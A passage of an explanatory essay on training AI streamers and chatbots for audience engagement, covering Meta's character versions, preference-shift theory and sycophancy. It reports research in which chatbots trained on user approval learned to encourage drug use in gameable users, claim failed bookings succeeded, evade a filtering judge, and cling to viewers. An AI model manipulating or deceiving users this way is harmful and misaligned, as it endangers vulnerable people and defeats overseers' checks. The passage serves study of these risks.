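| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Breadth rose most with version 14, by 8.8 per cent, and depth rose most with version 13, by 19.4 per cent. Each measure rose in seven of the eight tests, though not the same seven, and some of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Compounding the eight results gives increases of about 21 per cent in breadth and 74 per cent in depth, assuming that every week's gain lasted and that each version became the baseline for the next.

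The team also used engagement to choose training methods. It adopted a different reinforcement-learning algorithm after the algorithm raised breadth by 1.5 per cent in an A/B test. Prompts taken from the latest version's conversations raised depth by 10.6 per cent compared with older prompts. The version that first let the model decide when to send a picture, which also included other changes, gained 2.1 per cent in breadth.

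### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12's win rate on prompts from user traffic was 70.7 per cent, the highest of any version. On prompts from internal testers it was 43.7 per cent, meaning the reward model more often rated the previous version's replies higher. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth barely changed.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed version 12 towards replies that the reward model scored highly without much basis, and the high scores did not carry over to internal prompts or real users. The team then capped win rates at 65 per cent, with 60 per cent as the ideal, and treated a large difference between the two win rates as a warning.

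The evidence for setting the limit at 65 per cent in particular is weak. Version 11 exceeded it on user traffic and did well. Version 14 reached 68.1 per cent and had the largest gain in breadth, although the paper's main text says that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit. A second reward model, which compares the two replies side by side, put version 14 at 64 per cent, so the team may have had that figure in mind. Version 12 is more unusual for the 27-point gap between its two win rates than for the higher rate.

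### Why Meta did not reward user signals directly

The models that predicted whether users would continue chatting or give a thumbs-up broadly matched the annotators' reward model in which versions they scored higher. The team still judged these predictive models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

One problem was delayed feedback. When a chatbot asks a clarifying question and then gives a good answer, users tend to react to the answer and ignore the question that made it possible. A reward model trained on thumbs-up therefore scores a long, immediate answer higher than a short question that would have led to a better one. The same credit assignment problem affects donations to a streamer.

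The feedback also had an ending bias. People often give a thumbs-up as they leave, while both sides exchange thanks and good wishes, so the reward model learns to favour flattery and pleasantries. Nie's team compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, and it closely resembles the unnecessary goodbyes in the experiment with hearts.

The ratio of positive to negative labels also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. If users gave a thumbs-up to 4 per cent of replies in romantic role-play and 1 per cent of replies to image requests, a reward model could predict thumbs-up fairly well by recognising romance, without learning which of two romantic replies was better. A chatbot trained on its scores might then get higher scores by turning other conversations romantic, though the paper does not report that this happened.

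Finally, the earlier conversation confounded the scores. Someone who has enjoyed the previous ten messages is likely to react warmly to the next one, even if it is mediocre. The team found that their reward models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest reply.

Correcting the reward model does not always solve such problems. In one experiment, Nie's team removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the rise to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and now cleans up the training prompts too.

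These objections apply to using user signals as a direct reward. Meta continued to filter training data with the signals and to choose versions by how much people used each one.

### Wellbeing and dependence

The paper describes the characters as serving "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but it includes no measure of wellbeing or dependence in its main text or appendices. The full table of results, in one appendix, covers engagement, win rates, features of the replies (such as length, tone and refusals), language matching and technical benchmarks. The other appendix explains how the team calculated confidence intervals. The only other mention of "well-being" is in the title of another group's study in the reference list.

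The team discovered the failure of version 12 because they measured engagement itself, for which the reward model was a proxy. If engagement had also become a poor guide to what was good for users, none of the reported tests would have revealed it. A seven-day test is also too short to show whether someone has become dependent on a character. The team explicitly aimed to keep heavy users, and balanced their training data by conversation length partly for "power user retention".

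Meta screened characters with automatic classifiers and human reviewers, blocked unsafe messages, and required each new version to pass a review in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies. These checks detect unacceptable content, but a person can come to rely too heavily on a character even if it never produces any.

The lack of a measure is not evidence of harm, and users would probably endorse some of the improvements. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent. On prompts from user traffic, refusals of harmless requests fell from 48.8 per cent in version 9 to 20.4 per cent in version 15. More people may have come back because the characters had become better at what they were supposed to do.

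### Taobao's live-selling avatar

Taobao Live's avatar was also trained with reinforcement learning, but its reward did not come from viewers' behaviour. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report by the avatar's developers, describes an animated host that answers viewers' comments aloud during sales broadcasts. Nearly half the comments are questions about products, and about a fifth are casual chat.

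Real broadcasts supplied material for the training, but the reinforcement learning took place in a simulator. The simulator generates a comment, a list of goods and the conversation so far. The model being trained looks up prices or stock, sometimes gets a deliberate error back, and writes a reply. A language model judge then scores the attempt on four criteria: whether the reply is accurate, whether it meets the viewer's need, whether the model being trained used its tools sensibly, and whether it chose the right set of instructions for the situation. Long reasoning incurs a small penalty. The simulated scene can include a viewer putting something in a shopping cart as context, but the reward does not count it.

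Some of the same developers had used a language model to judge replies for correctness and helpfulness in an earlier system for answering shoppers during livestreams, described in *LiveThinking* (2025). *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, also used no audience signals, and its reward for game characters was even simpler. A reply scores 1 if it has the right format, contains between 1 and 100 characters of speech and does not closely repeat an earlier line, and 0 otherwise. Such rewards give the model no incentive to keep a player talking, but they also don't measure whether the player is having fun.

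Taobao's developers also improve the avatar without retraining the model, by editing the prompts, tools and checks around it. An AI system groups recent failures and proposes edits. A developer approves or alters the plan, tests the result and decides whether to keep it. In a trial on 482 labelled comments, the first round of edits raised accuracy from 82.4 to 92.1 per cent, but the score for meeting viewers' needs fell from 87.2 to 84.2 because the avatar had begun to refuse too many requests. A second round raised that score to 92.8 without reducing accuracy. Two further rounds made the results worse, so the team kept the second version. These edits were based on the judges' scores, but a company could use donations or watch time instead without changing the rest of the procedure.

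Taobao did use viewers' behaviour to evaluate the system. In a live test with 1,976,770 visitors, it gave the new system to a fifth of them and an older one to the rest. Visitors with the new system opened 0.91 per cent more product pages each. The evidence for this small effect is limited, because the company's dashboard marked the result as significant on one day and the report gives no confidence interval. The two systems also differed in several ways, so the test cannot show how much of the increase came from reinforcement learning.

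Companies usually run A/B tests to decide which system to keep. Page views would start to shape the avatar if Taobao used them to make that decision.

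## Why a system rewarded by its audience might learn to change that audience

In the examples so far, viewers don't change. Sam gives $5 when the streamer offers a song and $2 when it only says thank you, and would do the same next month. Real viewers change, partly because of what they watch, and some kinds of viewer pay far more and come back far more often than others. A system can therefore raise its reward by pleasing viewers as they are or by turning them into viewers who respond more. A preference shift is a change, caused by the system, in what a person wants or responds to.

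The concern that training would favour such shifts rests on five premises:

1. The reward depends on the viewer's state, meaning their tastes, habits, mood and attachments.
2. The system's behaviour alters that state.
3. Training or version selection credits the later gain to the earlier behaviour.
4. Some of the states that bring in more reward are worse for the viewer.
5. The search finds the behaviour that produces those states before the operators intervene.

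All five have to hold for the same system and the same change. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about a third.

### The attached viewer

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an AI streamer ends each session with one of two kinds of reply. A pleasant reply ("Thanks for coming, see you soon") earns a reward of 1.2 from a casual viewer and leaves them unchanged. A clinging reply ("Don't go yet, I hate it when you leave") earns 0.9 from a casual viewer, but has a 10 per cent chance each time of making them attached from the next session on. An attached viewer yields 5 per session, whatever the streamer says.

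If the streamer always clings, the viewer is still casual in session t with probability 0.9^(t − 1), so the expected reward in that session is

5 − 4.1 × 0.9^(t − 1).

Over n sessions this adds up to 5n − 41(1 − 0.9^n), compared with 1.2n for the pleasant reply.

| Sessions | Always pleasant | Always clinging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.89 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
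| 10 | 12 | 23.3 |

The clinging reply is behind for two sessions and ahead after three. By the tenth session it has earned nearly twice as much.

A clinging reply would still raise total reward on average if the chance of attachment were much smaller. One such reply at the start of ten sessions lowers reward by 0.3 and, if it works, adds 3.8 in each of the nine sessions that follow. Its chance of working therefore only has to be above 0.3 ÷ (9 × 3.8), or about 0.9 per cent. The result depends more on the assumption that an attached viewer is worth about four times as much as a casual one.

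### Putting the viewer into the mathematics

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person to this process. Alongside the outside state s there is a cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects the person's judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule

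T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a leads to a new outside state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is how a person in state θ would rate that step. In the streamer example θ is either "casual" or "attached", and a clinging reply moves a casual viewer to "attached" with probability 0.1.

A system trained on live engagement in effect maximises the sum of R_θ over time, where the person rates each step according to their cognitive state θ at that step. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, in which a person who enters the second cannot return to the first. They prove that if the changed person yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes the person.

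The system can affect users' hidden interests, θ, without observing them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about university politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A causal diagram of the system therefore needs a variable for users' hidden interests, and recommendations can affect later clicks by changing those interests.

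Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this path user tampering. A system exploits the path if its trained policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if the system's choices had no effect on users' preferences. The clinging streamer meets this definition because, if clinging never made anyone attached, training would favour the pleasant reply, which brings more immediate reward.

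They also tested whether a standard algorithm would find such a policy. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

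With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent about the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles, which these users clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this polarising strategy on a centrist, whom its choices could not shift.

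The simulation demonstrates that the algorithm learns to change users when doing so increases its reward. It can't show that real platforms offer such an opportunity, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule into it. They acknowledge that the simulation is far simpler than an industrial recommender.

### Can an entertainer change what its viewers are worth?

Loyal viewers of human VTubers pay more often than others, but they may have liked the streamer more from the start. In that case, making a casual viewer loyal might bring in little extra money. The gift experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence that a viewer's history matters, since people who happened to receive a subscription became more likely to give one. However, that effect came from another viewer's gift, not from anything the streamer said.

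*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence here that a chatbot's manner can change its users. In the trial, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted some versions to seek a relationship, through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, and others to avoid one. Users of the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and a greater intention to seek AI companionship in future.

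In the same trial, users found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, so training for attachment might settle on a fairly warm character rather than a desperate one. Participants talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the trial can't show whether attached users would otherwise have come back more often or paid more.

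A system can also change its audience without changing anyone's tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes. The paper distinguishes changes in who uses a system from changes in what a given person responds to. Inflammatory news, for example, may drive moderates away and leave an audience that likes it.

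Clinging can still be profitable if it drives people away. Suppose each clinging reply makes a fifth of the remaining casual viewers leave for good, in addition to the tenth who become attached. Clinging then overtakes the pleasant reply only after five sessions, and after ten it leads by 14.2 to 12 per original viewer. A developer who looked only at income would see an improvement, even though nearly two-thirds of the audience has gone by the tenth session and those who remain are mostly attached.

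### Training on single replies

Most chatbot training optimizes only the next reply. Nie and colleagues, for instance, used fixed portions of past conversations and trained Meta's characters only on the reply that came next. A streamer trained this way on each session's income would learn to give the pleasant reply, which earns 1.2, and stop giving the clinging one, which earns 0.9. Training on single replies therefore protects against strategies that sacrifice income now to earn more later.

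The protection fails if the score for a single reply already includes what happened later. Suppose the developer labels each reply with the viewer's spending over ten sessions, starting with the current one. The deployed version is pleasant except for an occasional clinging reply. When that reply comes in the first session, the expected label is

0.9 + (0.1 × 9 × 5) + (0.9 × 9 × 1.2) = 15.12,

compared with 12 for a pleasant reply. The model still chooses one reply at a time and plans nothing, yet training on these labels favours clinging.

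The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues proves a general version of this for recommenders. The recommender predicts a long-term measure, such as total watch time in a session, for each item it could show, then shows the item with the highest prediction. The developer repeatedly retrains it on the results and redeploys it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find. Accurate predictions are hard to get in practice, and people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the system, so real recommenders may fall well short of that policy.

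Companies train recommenders on delayed outcomes. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) combines early signals with rewards that take weeks to arrive, and its method beat short-term proxies in a live test on a recommender serving hundreds of millions of people. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest identifies behaviour early in a session that predicts whether a user will return, then rewards its recommenders when that behaviour occurs. The paper calls return signals "sparse, delayed, and only partially attributable to earlier recommendations".

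The information about the future can also come from a person. *MONA* (2025) describes a method in which the model optimises one step at a time, but its reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much that step improves later prospects. The model can learn far-sighted behaviour this way, but only behaviour that seems useful to the overseer. A prediction of later spending doesn't have this limit, because it can be accurate even if nobody knows why a reply leads people to spend more.

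A short horizon does not rule out influence either. If the clinging reply earned 1.3 at once, training on single sessions would favour it, and attachment would follow as a side effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in simulation. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot, and one trained for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

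A longer horizon can even protect users. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less, and only a longer measure would include that loss of trust. The 2024 paper cites this as one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. If clinging eventually drove away even attached viewers, a reward covering a whole year might penalize it, while a reward covering ten sessions would not.

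### How strongly can a few versions select?

Comparing versions over a week, as Meta did with its characters, can favour slow effects that no single update aimed at. With one session a day, a version that always clings earns 13.6 over the week, and one that is always pleasant earns 8.4. Even a version that clings in only one session out of twenty, at random, and is pleasant in the rest earns about 8.7, or 3.5 per cent more than the pleasant version. A large test could detect that difference, and the developer might keep the version without knowing why it did better.

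Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the general effect with a simple task. At each step, a learner could take an action that added 0.5 to its current reward but subtracted 1 from its next one. Each learner was trained only on its current reward, so it should always have taken the 0.5, and with ordinary training it learned to do so. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners then gave up the 0.5 to avoid losing 1 at the next step, although the reward rule had not changed.

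The researchers call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the reward, and hidden if the training method would not teach that behaviour even with unlimited practice. Selecting among learners can reveal an incentive that training on immediate reward had hidden. In a second experiment, with simulated news readers, selection among 20 learners improved predictions of what people would click on, but also made the readers' interests and the make-up of the readership change faster. Here too the researchers had built in the possibility of influence, by making each recommended article increase interest in its topic.

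How far this applies to companies depends on the number of versions they test. In the simple task, Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found that selection had this effect only when the population was large enough and the intervals between rounds were short enough. Meta tested eight public versions in about eight months. Eight decisions to keep or reject a version can have at most 2⁸ = 256 outcomes, which is far too few to build an elaborate strategy from nothing. Such decisions can only preserve and strengthen tendencies that some version already has.

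This causes less drift than keeping the best of five versions, as in the earlier example. If each new version differs from the current one by a random, normally distributed amount and the developer keeps whichever does better, the measured signal rises by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations per test, not 1.16. With a correlation of 0.2 between the signal and clinginess, eight tests raise clinginess by about 0.64 standard deviations, which is less than the typical difference between one version and the next. Selection this weak could make a character somewhat needier, but it is very unlikely to produce a plan like the simulated recommender's, with separate stages of profiling and polarising. Stronger pressure would have to come from automated tests of many versions or from training on long-term labels.

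### Whose preferences count?

Preference shifts are often welcome. A chess streamer may turn casual viewers into keen players, and a good companion may help a shy person enjoy company. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, accepts that preference change is natural. Attachment may be good for some viewers too. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks, but that does not by itself show harm.

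The reward does not distinguish good changes in viewers from bad ones, so the argument requires only that some of the changes that raise reward be bad. Whether a change is bad is hard to judge when it also alters the viewer's opinion of it. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he rates it at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

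Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose ratings a system should maximise, and find a weakness in each.

| What the system should maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Each moment's rating by the person at that moment | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Ratings by the person at the end | Ignores any objections the person had before changing |
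| Ratings by the person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Ratings by the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Each moment's rating, provided the system does not alter how the person changes | May permit little except doing nothing |
| The immediate rating only | Still permits clickbait |
| Ratings from one state that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the state |
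| An outcome that the person would prefer to inaction in every possible state | Often, only inaction qualifies |

The last option is the most cautious. It would rule out clinging if the casual viewer would rather not become attached, even if the attached viewer is glad of it. It might also rule out the chess streamer, if some viewers would have preferred not to start caring about chess.

In another of the paper's examples, however, the person would rather be left alone both before and after being changed, so there is no disagreement to settle. In the original state, the person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence moves the person into a second state, where the ratings are 25 and 20, and leaving the person alone reverses this. Influencing the person nine times gives the highest total over ten steps, 185, compared with 50 for always leaving them alone. An attached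 viewer who wishes the streamer would stop clinging but keeps paying would be in much the same position, which is clearly bad by the viewer's own standards before and after the change.

### Would the operators notice?

If an AI streamer begged people not to leave, viewers would notice and post clips, and a developer such as Vedal could decide that he disliked the behaviour. Version selection is also slow, so operators have months to react. The premise that the search succeeds before anyone intervenes is therefore easier to doubt for public entertainers than for private companions.

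On the other hand, operators may not notice a problem. Attached viewers come back more often and pay more, which looks like success on a dashboard that tracks retention and income. Any harm, such as lost sleep or neglected friends, wouldn't show up there. An occasional clingy line is also much harder to spot than a personality that has turned desperate overnight.

Having a harmless alternative may not help much either. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a simple policy that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. The simple policy received about as much reward as the trained recommender, but the learning algorithm still learned the polarising policy each time they retrained it. An operator who checked only the total reward would have had no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

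None of this shows how often systems learn to change their audiences outside simulations. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of undesirable preference influence in practice had "yet to be measured". The later paper on changing reward functions cites clickbait and chatbot flattery as real behaviour that fits the theory. Both can raise approval immediately, so neither is evidence that a deployed system has learned to accept less reward now in order to change people and get more reward later.

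### Incentives and intentions

A system's incentive to make viewers attached comes from its reward and its surroundings, so it can have that incentive without trying to make them attached. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines an incentive as a behaviour's tendency to increase reward during training. A system may never act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training settles on another behaviour that works fairly well.

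They reserve "intent" for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour affects an objective. A clinging AI streamer might not be doing that. The version that won a test may have happened to contain a few clinging phrases, or the model may have picked them up from human streamers in its training text, without any incentive.

One way to look for intent is to change a behaviour's consequences and see whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose a tester truthfully tells the streamer that a particular viewer is leaving the country tomorrow and will never watch again. A streamer that clings to viewers in order to earn more later would have no reason to cling to this one, whereas one that clings out of habit would probably carry on. The test is imperfect because a model might have learned from ordinary text that people say goodbye differently when parting for good.

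Viewers can become attached either way, but the difference affects which remedy is likely to work. A habit that came from selection might disappear once the developer stops rewarding it or edits out the phrases. A system that plans how to affect viewers might replace those phrases with others that have the same effect.

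## Sycophancy and manipulation when user approval is the reward

A thumbs-up is easier to interpret than a donation or a minute watched, because the user gives it to a particular reply. But the user rating the reply is also the person who asked for it, and people like to hear that they are right. Training on their approval could therefore teach a chatbot to flatter or even manipulate them.

### Sycophancy, deception and manipulation

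Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as a tendency to endorse what users say or imply even when the facts or good sense contradict them. Agreement alone isn't evidence of sycophancy, because users are often right. SycEval, one of three tests that Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, therefore measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when its answers are disputed. Even then, a low score may partly reflect stubbornness. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that give way less to users also tend to give way less to trustworthy sources, such as textbooks.

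Tact changes how a reply delivers bad news, whereas sycophancy leaves the bad news out or reverses it. Telling a writer "The ending works, but the opening is slow" is tactful, but "Send it to publishers today" is sycophantic if the opening is unreadable. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test called ELEPHANT, which counts softened criticism as one of four forms of social sycophancy. The others are validating the user, accepting the user's account of a situation, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict whichever side that is. Some of the replies the test counts as softened criticism are probably just tactful.

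Deception means leading someone to believe something false despite having the information to know better. For example, a chatbot deceives the user if it confirms a hotel booking just after receiving an error message, whereas a chatbot that gets a date wrong has made a mistake.

Manipulation means getting people to do or want something by exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness, or by hiding facts that would change their minds. Persuasion offers reasons that people can weigh and reject. An AI companion that lists the benefits of a yearly subscription is persuading the user, while one that says it will be heartbroken if they don't subscribe is manipulating them. These definitions describe behaviour, so a system can meet them without planning anything.

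### Flattery on request

Performers often say false things that nobody believes. When a villain in a game threatens the player, the threat is part of the entertainment.

A harder case is a companion character who flatters because the user asked for it. Suppose a user creates a character who adores her poetry. She knows the adoration is fiction, so it doesn't deceive her, and a character who criticized each poem would not be doing what she asked. Then she asks whether she should leave her job to write full time. If she wants a real answer, more adoration could mislead her. A reasonable rule is that the character may flatter her within the story, but the system should answer honestly when she is relying on it for a decision.

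That rule is hard to apply because Lena may not say which kind of answer she wants, and after months of praise she may not be sure herself. It is also hard to teach with thumbs-up ratings, because she may approve of the flattering reply whether or not she was playing, and the rating doesn't record which. A sycophancy test that counts validation has the opposite problem, since it would penalise the character for staying in its role.

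### Does training on approval cause sycophancy?

People tend to reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants preferred chatbots that validated them and were more willing to use those chatbots again. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that, in comparisons Anthropic collected for training, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. A reward model trained on such data can learn to score agreement highly.

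Shapira and colleagues work out when this would make a chatbot more sycophantic. In the simplest case, all replies that agree with a user's false claim earn one reward and all replies that correct it earn another. Their result then reduces to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βΔ),

where Δ is the number of points by which agreement outscores correction and β is the strength of the training. Suppose β is 1 and the chatbot initially agrees with false claims 30 per cent of the time. If agreement scores one point more, the chatbot ends up agreeing 54 per cent of the time. If correction scores one point more, the figure falls to 14 per cent. A chatbot that agreed only 1 per cent of the time to begin with would rise only to 2.7 per cent, even with a reward that favours agreement.

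The researchers tested publicly available reward models on questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Best-of-N selection then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimising for approval can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on some subjects and more sycophantic on others.

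Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer the reply that agrees with it. Users who give a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts, while paid raters often judge replies to other people's.

Yang and colleagues found a partly contrary result. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had already learned from examples of good replies, and by then their sycophancy scores were at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. A chatbot's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that its developer rewarded approval. However, the study didn't test training on live feedback from users,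 so it doesn't show what happens when approval is the main reward.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used user approval as the only reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already had safety training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for simulated users.

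In each round, the current chatbot talked to these users. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. Unlike standard RLHF, KTO doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

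Conversations lasted one or two turns, in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users tended to reward | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | Not hearing about an error | To claim success after the booking tool failed, or steer users away from booking |
| Advice on actions | Conversations in which they took a risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers and nudge them into it |
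| Politics | Agreement with their views | To endorse even extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations, apart from some in the advice setting. It already agreed a good deal with users' politics, however. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot told him it was a great idea. In another, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, then congratulated the patient for doing so.

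The chatbot could find these replies only by occasionally producing them at random. Williams and colleagues were surprised that this was enough to overcome its safety training so quickly. They also trained three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and concluded that a variety of safety-trained models can learn to exploit such feedback.

### How the chatbot came to target a few users

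In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded support for harmful urges. That is unrealistic, because many people who ask for help with an addiction want to stop. So the researchers divided the users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful support, and those who rewarded appropriate advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user, like those a companion app with memory might supply. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

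Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the rest appropriate advice. One comparison used two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. Both sent the same message, but one was described as independent and the other as suggestible. The chatbot suggested that the independent Mateo look for the causes of his anger. It told the suggestible one that his staff and family were weak and that he should shout at them more.

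Suppose independent users rate sensible advice at 8 and harmful encouragement at 3, while gameable users rate sensible advice at 3 and harmful encouragement at 9. With these invented ratings, training favours a model that gives sensible advice to independent users and harmful encouragement to gameable ones.

| What the chatbot does | Independent users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average rating |
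|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower ratings, so training on the average user's reaction would prevent it. Encouraging only gameable users earns the highest average rating, but the gain is so small that a developer monitoring the average would hardly notice it.

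The chatbot doesn't need to be certain which users are gameable. With the invented ratings, encouragement has a higher expected rating than sensible advice whenever the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 5/11, or about 45 per cent. Suppose 2 per cent of users are gameable, and a phrase such as "just tell me it's okay" appears in messages from 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the others. A user who writes it then has about a 65 per cent chance of being gameable, so encouragement has the higher expected rating. If 5 per cent of the others write it instead of 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 27 per cent, and sensible advice has the higher expected rating.

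The chatbot did not need the label "gullible" to target gameable users. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, it learned to target them even faster when its notes linked them with the colour red and the others with blue. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first. In harder versions, the chatbot had no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so it had to rely largely on how they responded. About 75 per cent of its conversations with gameable users were then harmful, as were 20 per cent of those with the others. Poor identification therefore doesn't necessarily protect people, because some users receive harmful replies that they would not have rewarded.

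The blog post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, as long as there are enough examples to learn from. If that is right, a large service is at greater risk than a small one with the same mix of users. At Meta, users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand, so a million messages would yield about 1,000 hearts. If the most gameable 2 per cent of users reacted as often as everyone else, about 20 of those hearts would come from them, compared with about 20,000 for a billion messages.

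### Adding safety data and a judge

The researchers first mixed examples of safe and unsafe replies into each round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings, but was not very effective even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried guiding the judge with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of different versions did not add up when they were combined.

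The judge failed in two ways. In therapy talk and politics, it filtered out most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The remaining data contained mild cases in which a slightly more indulgent reply had received a better rating. Training on these cases reinforced indulgence in general, and the chatbot began giving replies far more extreme than any in its training data. According to the blog post, the judge was rejecting almost all the therapy conversations by the end of training.

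In the booking setting, after the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking at all. When one user wanted tickets to a film festival, it said that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge often let such replies through, although it had the error message and instructions to treat hiding errors as deception. The filter made the problem worse in one respect, because a user would eventually discover a missing booking but might never question advice not to book. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares this to "whack a mole", because removing one manipulative behaviour leads to another while the incentive remains.

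### Why standard tests missed the change

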